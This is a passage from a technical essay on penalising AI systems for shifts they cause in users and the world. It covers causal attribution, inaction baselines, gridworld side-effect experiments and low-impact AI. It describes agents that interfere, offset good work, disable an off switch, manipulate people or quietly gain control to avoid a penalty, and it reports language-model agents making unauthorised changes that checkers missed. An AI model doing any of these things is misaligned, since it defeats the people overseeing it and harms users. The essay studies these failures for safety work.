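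the largest average change that any of its available actions would make. A penalty would fix one alternative $f$ instead of searching for the largest effect, since a firm may have great power and leave it unused. But the averaging over individuals is worth keeping. If a feed raises politics by ten points for half the readers and lowers it by ten for the other half, the overall share stays the same and a penalty on the share is zero. The average individual change is ten points.

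Every version of the definition depends on the choice of the alternative $\pi'$. Suppose any feed the app could show raises interest in politics by five points, because every feed contains some headlines. This increase is exogenous if $\pi'$ shows another feed, but agent-caused if $\pi'$ shows no feed. Many designers choose an agent that does nothing as $\pi'$, though this also has difficulties.

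### Shifts that designers want

Causing a shift can be the purpose of a system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works well, drivers brake and the system encounters fewer crashes than it would have otherwise. A penalty on agent-caused shift would penalize the system for every crash it prevented.

In Fybish and Susnjak's two main examples, both models cause a shift under the definition, but that fact alone tells us little about the shift's effect. The readmission model triggers follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital, which makes its predictions false. The second model predicts mortality, and a high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient's death then makes the prediction true.

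Krueger and colleagues separate desirable from undesirable shift by whether it serves the system's goal. This works for collisions, because everyone agrees that fewer are better, and a designer can leave crash counts out of the distance. It works less well for a news feed, because a designer who could say exactly which changes in readers serve the goal could write that into the reward and would have little need for a penalty.

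### When two causes strengthen each other

Suppose the news app's operator somehow knew the share of politics in all four versions of the year:

| | No election | Election |
|---|---|---|
| **No promotion** | 20% | 24% |
| **Promotion** | 27% | 35% |

Promotion adds 7 points in a quiet year and 11 in an election year. The election adds 4 points without promotion and 8 with it. Separately, the two causes account for $7+4=11$ of the 15 points. The other 4 arise only when both are present, perhaps because readers who follow a campaign click more often on promoted political stories. In Lee and Zrnic's formula, promotion has the same effect in both years if the weight $\alpha_t$ stays constant, so the election could produce this pattern only by changing $\alpha_t$ as well as the outside distribution.

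The feed accounts for 11 points in the same-date comparison, where the election happens in both cases and only the feed differs. The same method gives 8 points for the election. These add up to 19, more than the whole increase, because each result includes the 4 shared points.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this double counting. It adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages each cause's contributions. The feed contributes 7 if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, so it gets 9. The election gets the average of 4 and 8, which is 6, and the two shares add up to 15.

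No other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable causes get equal shares. These conditions make sense for business partners dividing a profit. They are less compelling here, because no one will be penalized for the election's 6 points. The result also depends on how one counts causes. Suppose we treat the election as two events, a campaign and a vote, neither of which affects reading without the other. The feed now contributes 7 if it comes first or second and 11 if it comes last. Its share falls from 9 to about 8.3, though nothing about the readers has changed.

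The figures correspond to different questions, so even knowing all four percentages can't determine which one is right. Stopping the promotion would lower the share by 11 points this year, but by 7 points in a year like those in training. The 9-point figure comes from a convention for dividing up the total.

They also lead to different behaviour. Suppose promoting politics earns the recommender just enough proxy reward to offset a penalty on ten points. If the penalty counts 7 or 9 points in an election year, the recommender promotes politics, and if it counts 11, the recommender stops. Under the same-date comparison, the recommender would promote politics in quiet years, when the effect is 7 points, and hold back in election years, when readers respond more strongly. If the penalty always counted 7 points, the recommender would promote politics in both.

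The best of these figures for a penalty meant to influence decisions is 11, because it measures what depends on the decision. Using it penalises the recommender for responsiveness in readers that the election created. This would matter if the penalty were meant to assign blame, but a recommender that can see the campaign can take it into account. If the recommender has to choose a policy before anyone knows whether there will be an election, the expected effect is more appropriate. At even odds of an election, that is 9 points, which happens to equal the Shapley value.

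### When either of two causes would have been enough

Causes can also make each other redundant. Suppose readers use two news apps, and promoting politics on either one raises the share of politics in their reading from 20% to 35%, where it levels off. If both apps promote politics, stopping one changes nothing, so the same-date comparison gives each app an effect of zero, even though together they raised the share by 15 points.

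Lawyers call this comparison the but-for test, under which an act causes an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates a problem with the test, which is that neither lightning nor an arsonist counts as the cause of a fire that either alone would have started.

Cases like this one are among the main tests for theories of actual causation, which are meant to identify what caused a particular event. In the most influential theory, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, we check whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause when certain other facts are held fixed. Versions of the theory differ over what we may hold fixed. In the version in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, we may suppose that the second app does not promote politics. The outcome then depends on the first app, so each app is a cause. In *A Modification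 of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) allows us to hold other facts only at their actual values. Because the second app did promote politics, changing the first still makes no difference, and the cause is the two apps together. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a later approach in which a cause is a necessary member of some set of conditions that suffices for the outcome, so each app is again a cause.

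Halpern's modified definition of causation does better than the but-for test when one cause preempts another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

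A news feed could raise the share of politics to 35% in spring, though the election would have raised it to the same level by autumn anyway. Under Halpern's definition, the feed is still the cause in autumn. The same-date comparison gives an effect of 15 points in summer and none in autumn. This comparison is more useful for a penalty, because it counts only the months in which readers differed from what they would have been without the feed.

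A penalty also needs an amount, and these definitions only sort causes from non-causes. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives a common measure, the degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{1+|\Gamma|},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the smallest set of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the candidate. For each of the two apps, $\Gamma$ contains only the other app, so its degree is one half. A penalty could then count half of the 15 points against each.

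Suppose each app gains as much from promotion as it would lose to a penalty on five points. Under the but-for test, neither app is penalized, so both can go on promoting. Under the degree of responsibility, each is penalized for 7.5 points, which exceeds its gain, so each does better by stopping. If only one stops, the other becomes fully responsible for 15 points and has even more reason to stop. The rule discourages an action that makes no difference by itself, and if both apps stop, readers return to 20%.

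However, *AUDITA* (2026), which uses degrees of responsibility to attribute harm among several AI agents, notes that they need not sum to one. If there are three apps and any two are enough to cause the shift, each has a degree of one half, and the penalties together cover 22.5 points for a shift of 15. The basic measure also assumes yes-or-no variables, so a designer has to extend it or choose a threshold for the outcome, such as a 35% share.

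Competition between platforms can produce the same redundancy. Hardt and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which people adapt their behaviour to get a favourable decision from one of two firms. If the firms offer perfect substitutes, each has zero performative power in equilibrium, because people would go to the other firm if either became more demanding. Hardt and colleagues also point out that firms with little individual power could shift the distribution considerably by colluding. When the two apps run copies of the same recommender, the alternative policy should change both copies at once, so that the but-for test gives the full 15 points.

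The penalty for a shift can also nearly vanish when many agents each cause a small part of it. Suppose a hundred apps each serve one percent of all readers, and each raises the share of politics among its own readers by 15 points. Each app then moves the overall share by only 0.15 points. If the penalty is the plain difference in share, the hundred penalties add up to the full 15 points. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so the hundred KL penalties add up to less than one percent of the penalty for a single app that caused the entire shift. Measuring each app's effect on its own readers avoids this.

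Researchers have not settled on one account of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that a universal mathematical definition "has been elusive" and that some authors argue for using several. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, also make every causal claim relative to a model of the world, so two engineers who model readers differently may disagree about what the feed caused even if they apply the same definition. *AUDITA* can check its answers by replaying a run of software agents exactly, with one message changed, but nobody can replay a year of readers' behavior that way.

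### When the effect passes through people

A news feed changes the world mostly through its readers. Suppose the feed reports that a town's water is contaminated. Readers protest, the council resigns, and politics fills the local news for months. None of this would have happened without the report, so under the same-date comparison, all of it counts as caused by the feed.

Turner, in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a forum post about penalties on side effects, argues that rules for such cases face a trade-off. The argument has five steps:

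1. A penalty on everything that would not have happened without the agent includes people's reactions to it.
2. An agent that pays for people's reactions can lower its penalty by preventing them.
3. A penalty that leaves out whatever people decide costs the agent nothing when it gets people to act for it.
4. An agent that can influence people can then avoid the penalty by working through them, by threats or more direct coercion.
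5. There may be no test, free of value judgements, that separates decisions an agent forced on people from decisions they made themselves.

In Turner's example for the first two steps, the agent moves a vase to where a person can break it. If the person breaks it, the agent is penalized, so it has a reason to stop the person. Turner calls such an agent clingy. A commenter replied that immobilizing people would itself be a large effect, so the same penalty might discourage this and lead the agent to avoid undue influence instead.

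That reply is stronger under some references than others. If the reference is the training data, in which nobody protested, preventing the protest brings the world closer to it. If the reference is this year without the report, people are going about their lives, so immobilizing them would be a large departure. Even then, the agent gains by cancelling reactions it has provoked. After publishing its report, the app could bury every follow-up so that readers lose interest and go back to what they would have been doing. Turner raised the same concern in his answer to the commenter, saying he saw no way to count "stopping humans from having effects" without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset what it has done.

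At each step, Turner's own proposal compares the results of acting with the results of stopping, and it attributes people's responses to them rather than to the agent. It assumes that the agent can identify everyone else who makes choices and predict them perfectly. Under these assumptions, Turner argues, the agent is penalized for its own effects and has no reason to restrain anyone. But the news app could then invent the contamination and receive no penalty for the resulting protest. The commenter thought this incentive to manipulate people could be very bad, and wondered whether combining the two comparisons could remove both problems.

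Another idea in the exchange was to penalize any departure from the sequence of changes that would have occurred without the agent. Turner thought this might avoid both manipulation and immobilized people, but that the agent could then hardly improve anything. The commenter objected that the penalty would still reward offsetting. If the agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards departs from the baseline, in which they are dead, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

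The fifth step matters most, because a good test for forced decisions would let a penalty count those decisions and exempt the rest. Turner asks how a rule could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something after which a person decides to break it. He suspected that a solution, if one exists, would limit what people know in the comparison or use something like the Shapley value.

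The Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish these cases. When the agent holds a person at gunpoint, the vase breaks only if the agent makes the threat and the person complies, so each gets half the responsibility. When the agent merely mentions the vase and the person breaks it out of spite, both contributions are again necessary, so the split is the same. To give the armed agent more than half, someone has to decide that a person under threat does not count as a separate cause, which is the kind of value judgement that Turner hoped to avoid.

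A designer could instead make that judgement openly and treat different kinds of influence differently. The penalty might count readers' reactions to false reports but exempt their reactions to accurate ones. The protest over contaminated water would then not be penalised if the water was contaminated. This fits the view of Krueger and colleagues that good arguments and evidence may change people's preferences. However, someone would have to judge accuracy, and the penalty would still miss a lot of influence. For example, a feed could raise the share of politics to 35% without penalty by promoting only true political stories.

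## Comparing with an agent that does nothing

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects, which are changes to the world that an agent's task did not require, often uses an agent that does nothing as the alternative policy $\pi'$. This choice does not specify when the inactivity begins. The world will be in a different state if the agent has done nothing since deployment than if it acted normally and stopped a moment ago.

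### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a side-effect penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline.

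The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t=s_0$, the world as it was when the agent began. For the news app, this is the fixed reference of 20%, under which the feed gains by hiding election news.

Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they built a gridworld named Sushi to test for it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty based on the starting state counts the meal as damage, and the agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt.

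The inaction baseline, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since step 0. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer adds to the penalty. For the news app, suppose doing nothing means listing stories in order of publication, which gives the 24% that readers would have reached without promotion. The penalty then counts 11 points, as in the same-date comparison.

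This baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their Vase gridworld, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every later step that the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. A news feed could do something similar if its operator gives it a one-off reward for each reader who subscribes to a local bulletin. If those readers would not have subscribed otherwise, the feed can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by steering them to cancel.

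The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did up to step $t-1$ and then done nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues took the idea from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. Each action adds to the penalty once, in the same step it is rewarded, so reversing it later does not cancel that penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts this baseline for a similar reason, and also because under it an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty.

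Suppose promotion adds one point a month to readers' interest in politics for eleven months, and the added interest lasts. With the inaction baseline, the monthly penalty rises from one point in the first month to eleven in the eleventh, for a total of 66, and stays at eleven every month after that. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is one point in each of the eleven months and zero afterwards. Once the promotion ends, a feed with the inaction baseline can reduce its penalty by hiding political stories until readers' interest is back at 24%. With the stepwise baseline, hiding them only adds to the penalty, because listing stories in order of publication would leave readers' interest unchanged.

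But some offsetting is desirable. If the feed has wrongly convinced readers that their town's water is contaminated, a correction brings them closer to what they would have believed without the feed, which lowers the penalty under the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline starts from the world as it is, including the false belief. A correction then counts as a new change, or at best adds no penalty, so the feed has no incentive from the penalty to publish one.

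### Effects that appear later

Comparing states one step apart misses any effect that takes longer. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the baseline starts from a state where the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the penalty never counts the damage.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts. After each action, they take the actual state and the baseline state and work out how each would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. They then compare the two futures. If $V_x(s)$ measures some aspect $x$ of a state's value, its rollout value is

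$$RV_x(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent is inactive from time $t$. The penalty depends on the difference in rollout value between the actual state and the baseline.

Suppose the feed suggests in June that readers follow a political commentator who rarely posts before the campaign starts in October. This hardly changes what they read in June. By October they follow the commentator in both the actual world and the stepwise baseline, so a one-step comparison shows no effect from the feed. Rolling out the futures with and without the suggestion from the day it was made shows the effect, because readers follow the commentator in only one of them.

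Discounting reduces the weight of delayed effects. With $\gamma=0.99$ per day, a permanent five-point rise that begins after 120 days counts as only about 1.5 points. The earlier method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compares the two futures at a single later date and misses anything that happens after it. Both methods require predicting how readers would behave under a feed that nobody is running. In the gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

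### The gridworld experiments

They tested each baseline with three deviation measures. Two of these depend on reachability. Let $\rho(x;y)$ be one if $y$ is the current state $x$ or the agent can certainly get there from $x$, and zero if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) Unreachability is $1-\rho(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline. Relative reachability is the average loss of options across all states:

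$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac1{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\rho(s'_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

A world with two vases has four states, depending on which vases are intact. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the relative reachability penalty is $\tfrac12$. If it breaks both, it can't reach three of them, and the penalty is $\tfrac34$. Unreachability is 1 either way, because the agent can't return to the state with both vases intact.

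The third measure, attainable utility, averages the change in the reward the agent could collect under each of a set of other reward functions. Relative reachability, as written above, counts only losses, while attainable utility normally counts both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues tried both versions of each measure.

They added a third gridworld, Box, in which a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. Sushi also gives 50 for reaching the goal, and Vase gives 50 for taking the vase off the belt.

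The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the expected long-term reward for each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes per run, with 20 runs for each combination. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. The penalties did as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
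|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | Relative reachability and attainable utility score 0; unreachability avoids interference | All do well | Unreachability scores 0; the others do well |
| **Inaction** | All do well | Most versions lead to offsetting | Unreachability scores 0; the others do well |
| **Stepwise inaction** | All do well | All do well | Unreachability scores 0; the others do well |

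The failures in Sushi are the clearest evidence of interference. With no penalty, the agent left the sushi alone most of the time, and adding a penalty made it take the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result for each penalty, so none of those weights prevented the interference. Both routes to the goal are equally short, so even a small penalty can determine which one the agent takes. Unreachability avoided the problem only because the agent could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not influence the agent's choice.

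Offsetting in Vase depended on whether taking the vase off the belt counted as a deviation. The agent can put the vase back, so undiscounted measures that count only losses gave no penalty for removing it, and the agent had nothing to offset. All measures that count changes in both directions led to offsetting, as did discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided it, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning.

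In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses disabled the switch. The versions that counted changes in both directions left it alone, but they were also the ones that put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted unreachability passed both tests but failed in Box. No measure tested with the inaction baseline passed all four tests.

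With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three main gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues did not run the off-switch test with that baseline because their rollout method requires an environment without randomness. They also chose each weight using a performance score that is hidden from the agent and reflects what the designer really wants. A news feed has no such score. The experiments are good evidence that a poor baseline causes interference or offsetting, but weaker evidence that the stepwise baseline would prevent them outside a gridworld.

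### When doing nothing does harm

In these experiments, doing nothing means taking a special action, the no-op, that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no additional damage compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but see no general way to define such a default.

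A news feed has a similar problem if it normally filters out fraud. Suppose one story in ten would be a scam without filtering, and the feed's choices reduce this to one in twenty. If the baseline is an unfiltered list, a measure that counts only harm gives no penalty for the remaining scams, even if the feed could easily have removed them. A measure that counts changes in both directions penalizes the feed for the scams it removed.

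The operator could define inaction in several ways, such as showing a blank page, stories in order of publication, random stories or yesterday's page. Each gives a different estimate of how much the feed changed its readers. If the feed was already promoting politics yesterday, for instance, comparing with yesterday's page hides the effects of that promotion. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* credits a blog post by Kosoy with an alternative baseline, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. In the news app, an editor would pick the stories. This baseline avoids the crash in the car example because a human would steer, but the penalty then exempts any influence on readers that the editor would also have had.

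### How people react when the agent is absent

Even a harmless form of inaction can change what people do. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the agent on. They imagine that the agent's start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities of future events differ between $X$ and $\neg X$.

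The randomness of the gas matters because real outages often have causes that also affect the outcome. If the news app's servers tend to crash on election night, then days without the feed are also days when readers care most about politics. Comparing days with and without an outage would make the feed look less influential than it is. A random fault avoids this problem because it is no more likely on election night than on any other night.

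Armstrong and Levinstein identify two ways people's reactions could spoil the comparison. The signal is extremely unlikely to fail, so people who see it fail may conclude that they misunderstand something about the world. The baseline would then be a world in which engineers are alarmed, and an agent that alarmed no one would appear to have had a large effect. People may also try to start the agent again. The agent would then be running in both worlds, so the comparison would measure only the effect of a short delay and miss almost everything the agent does.

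They suggest preventing the alarm by making the rare failure look like a common one. Suppose the signal first passes through a stage that blocks it one time in a hundred, and people can't tell which stage failed. If the gas blocks one signal in a million, about 9,999 of every 10,000 failures occur at the earlier stage, so people who see a failure will assume it was an ordinary one. Since they expect such failures now and then, they can also agree in advance not to restart the agent immediately. The agent still uses the rare failure in the gas for its comparison.

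Readers will probably notice if a news app's feed goes blank, and many will open another app within minutes. That app may promote politics just as heavily, in which case the comparison shows no effect from the feed, as with the two redundant apps. The stepwise baseline shortens the absence to a single step, which makes such reactions less likely but still possible. For example, a reader who finds one blank page may reload it and get the same stories a second later.

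### Small actions and distant events

Any action changes the world in more ways than anyone could list. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. Because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. They argue that the breakfast should not count as a large impact, because many other trivial events could also have swung the election.

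A penalty that compares two single histories, one with the agent and one without, would count the whole change of government. Over a longer period it would count much more, since small disturbances in a chaotic system such as the weather grow until the two histories have little in common. If the penalty is then near its maximum whatever the agent does, deliberate damage adds almost nothing to it. If the agent is powerful enough to bring the world back towards the baseline, the penalty would encourage it to do so, perhaps by taking control of the weather. Such interventions would be far larger than the ones the penalty was supposed to prevent.

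Armstrong and Levinstein's first step is coarse-graining, which means ignoring most of the detail. They describe each possible world by a long list $V$ of broad measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the brightness of the night at the South Pole. Worlds with the same list count as the same. They would use millions or even billions of such measurements, so that an agent could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any list:

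$$\max_{V}\,\big|P(V\mid X)-P(V\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

Without coarse-graining, the comparison would fail because the agent's presence is itself a difference. Any world that contains the running agent has zero probability given $\neg X$, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite, much as it was for dates that never recur.

Coarse-graining alone does not remove the incentive to control the world, since even the air pressure in Dhaka will eventually depend on what the agent had for its first task. The more important step is to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains why this works, using the butterfly that sets off a distant tornado. In an otherwise identical world without the flap, the tornado does not occur. But there are many slightly different ways for the butterfly to flap its wings, and many ways for it not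 to, and about the same proportion of each leads to a tornado. After enough time,

$$P(\text{tornado}\mid\text{flap},k)\;\approx\;P(\text{tornado}\mid\text{no flap},k)\;\approx\;P(\text{tornado}),$$

where $k$ is the exact state of the rest of the weather. The tornado depends on the flap, yet the flap does not make a tornado more likely. A penalty on the change in probability is therefore close to zero, and the agent has nothing to cancel.

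In the news app, suppose unpredictable events set the share of politics at either 30% or 40% each week, with equal probability, whatever the feed does. If we separately simulate one week with the feed and one without it, the two shares differ by ten points half the time, so the average penalty is 5 points even though the feed has no influence. Now suppose the feed raises the share by three points, to either 33% or 43%. The four equally likely differences are 3, 7, 13 and 3 points, so the average penalty is 6.5, only 1.5 points higher, although the feed's real effect is 3 points. Comparing the average share with and without the feed gives the correct effect in both cases, 0 and 3 points.

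### Where comparing probabilities falls short

The result still depends on how coarse the measurements are. If the list records the share of politics only in ten-point bands, 30% and 33% fall into the same band, as do 40% and 43%. The largest change in probability is then zero, and the feed's effect goes unmeasured. With one-point bands, the largest change is one half. It is also one half if the feed raises the share by eight points instead of three, because this formula measures how much the probabilities change, not how far readers have moved.

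Park's argument applies to chaotic systems after a long time, and he restricts it to deterministic physics. Readers' habits may behave differently. Someone who has developed a taste for politics over months of promoted stories may keep it for years, and then the change in probability persists too. The penalty should work this way, exempting accidental effects that nobody could predict and counting the ones that last. Chaos is therefore not a reason to ignore lasting effects on readers.

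The penalty also depends on the agent's foresight, because the probabilities in Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty are the agent's own estimates. They note that their approach is easier with an agent of limited foresight. An agent that can't predict the consequences of a breakfast assigns Alice and Bob the same chances whether or not it acts. A much better predictor might know that the apricots will decide the election. It would then face a large penalty for an ordinary breakfast and would again have a reason to cancel the consequences. An agent can also keep its penalty low by remaining ignorant of what its actions do.

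An agent can also control an outcome without changing its probability. Suppose two candidates in a local election each have a 50% chance of winning. The feed picks one by coin toss and promotes that candidate so heavily that they always win. Before the toss, each candidate still has a 50% chance, so a penalty on the result alone is zero, even though the feed decides the election. Another measure proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein would probably detect this. It depends on how much randomly chosen data about the future an ideal observer would need before the data became about ten times as likely with the agent on as with it off, or the reverse. Months of one-sided coverage would leave plenty of evidence, so a small sample would be enough. The measure would also penalize harmless traces, such as readers mentioning the app to their friends.

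These traces are a problem for the whole approach. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if people notice an AI has done something, their reports and discussions may influence economic policy or the later development of AI. The penalty may then have no safe weight. As designers lower the weight from a very high value, the agent might do nothing for a long time and then jump straight to dangerous behaviour.

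One way to allow intended effects is to exclude the agent's output from the comparison. If $O$ is the agent's message, the penalty compares $P(V\mid X,O)$ with $P(V\mid\neg X,O)$. A random process could have produced the same message in the world without the agent. This exempts the message's effects but still penalizes an agent that influences the world in other ways. The exemption suits a system that gives one piece of advice, though Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the advice itself may be dangerous. It would make the penalty useless for a news feed, which influences readers almost entirely through the stories it shows.

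Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a powerful agent that took control of everything on the list could set the measurements to whatever values it wanted. They want the penalty to stop the agent before it starts making sweeping changes. Whether this works depends on the agent's options at that point. The penalty discourages gaining control if doing so would disturb many measurements for a while, but it may encourage gaining control if the agent expects to do so unnoticed or to cancel the disturbance before anyone takes the measurements. Comparing probabilities removes the incentive to cancel unpredictable effects, but not predictable ones.

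### Tests with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure the side effects of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most of this work looks for harmful actions during evaluation. Such tests often compare the system's state before and after the agent's work, which amounts to a starting-state baseline. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) plants marked records in a database and counts those that the agent lost or altered beyond what the task warranted and that a recovery procedure can't restore.

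Comparing states can find damage that other checks miss. In one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three language models caused damage in 20 runs, and the task's checker scored 18 of those runs as successes. The checker tested only the field the task mentioned, but the agents had changed descriptions, notes or plans elsewhere. Across all seven sets of runs on that task, the checker missed 19 of 39 cases of damage.

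*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a list of permitted changes. It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change that the user had not authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question before changing anything. Such a list handles intended effects well, because moving a meeting is not a side effect if the user asked for it. But someone has to write the list for each task, and it doesn't measure how much harm an unauthorized change does.

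Gridworlds are now also used to test language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests four models on text versions of the suite that Box comes from, without training them on it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the box-pushing task to test whether an agent can learn what is dangerous from simple warnings. The shortcut, which pushes the box into the corner, earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 of true reward, while the safe detour earns 43 of both. For the detour to score higher, a side-effect penalty would therefore have to take just over two points more from the shortcut than from the detour.

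*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method closer to the stepwise baseline. It penalizes an agent's action according to how much a panel of overseers' scores for that action differ from their scores for a cautious default action. Overman and Bayati assume that the default does no harm. In text games with no way to do nothing, they used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the default.

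The office tasks can't reveal interference because the test replays the agent's changes and nothing else happens. A suitable test would have a colleague edit the same calendar while the agent is working. Comparing with the starting state would count the colleague's edits as the agent's, and an agent trained to reduce that difference would have an incentive to undo them.

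## Comparing with how people would have changed anyway

A news feed has no obvious off state, because every page of stories is a selection that may influence its readers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, therefore compare a recommender with a neutral policy instead of an inactive one. Ideally, they would compare its users with people who could see and process all available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random. They call the preference changes users would undergo with this random recommender "natural preference shifts".

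In the news app, a random feed would show election stories in proportion to how many the publishers wrote. Any rise in readers' interest in politics under that feed would count as natural.

### From clicks to preferences

Logs record what people clicked, but the comparison concerns what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and each item as a vector $x$, and they measure the user's engagement with the item as $x^\top u_t$. The recommender shows a slate $s$, a selection of items, and the user picks item $x$ with probability

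$$P(x\mid s,u_t)\;\propto\;P_s(x)\,e^{\beta_c x^\top u_t},$$

where $P_s(x)$ is the item's share of the slate and $\beta_c$ expresses how consistently the user picks preferred items. The method assumes that the designer knows this rule. It does not assume that the designer knows how preferences change, which it learns in three steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this into a prediction of the next click, and training improves the network until its predictions fit the clicks in the logs.
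2. To test a new recommender before deployment, the designer lets it choose a slate, draws a simulated click from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Many such runs show how preferences would probably develop.
3. To compare with the random feed, a second network works backwards from a user's later clicks to the preferences the user started with. A third network predicts how those would have developed under random slates.

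The third step gives a same-date comparison for each user. Its main weakness is that different preferences can produce the same clicks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but did not find it a problem in their experiments. When they gave the network a wrong choice rule, it also predicted clicks less well, so a designer could notice at least some errors of this kind.

### A distance that can be negative

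The penalty has two baselines, the user's initial preferences $u_0$ and the natural preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. For either one, written $u_t^{\text{safe}}$, the distance is

$$D(u^\pi,u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[x_t^\top u_t^\pi-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $u_t^\pi$ stands for the user's preferences under the recommender $\pi$, and $x_t$ for the items the user chose from its slates. The formula takes the engagement these items produced and subtracts the engagement they would have produced if the same user had had the baseline preferences.

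$D$ is a signed difference in engagement, so it is not a true distance. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. If a reader's natural preferences lie 60 degrees to one side of a story and their actual preferences lie 60 degrees to the other, $D$ is zero even though the two sets of preferences are 120 degrees apart. If the actual preferences are further from the story than the natural ones, $D$ is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

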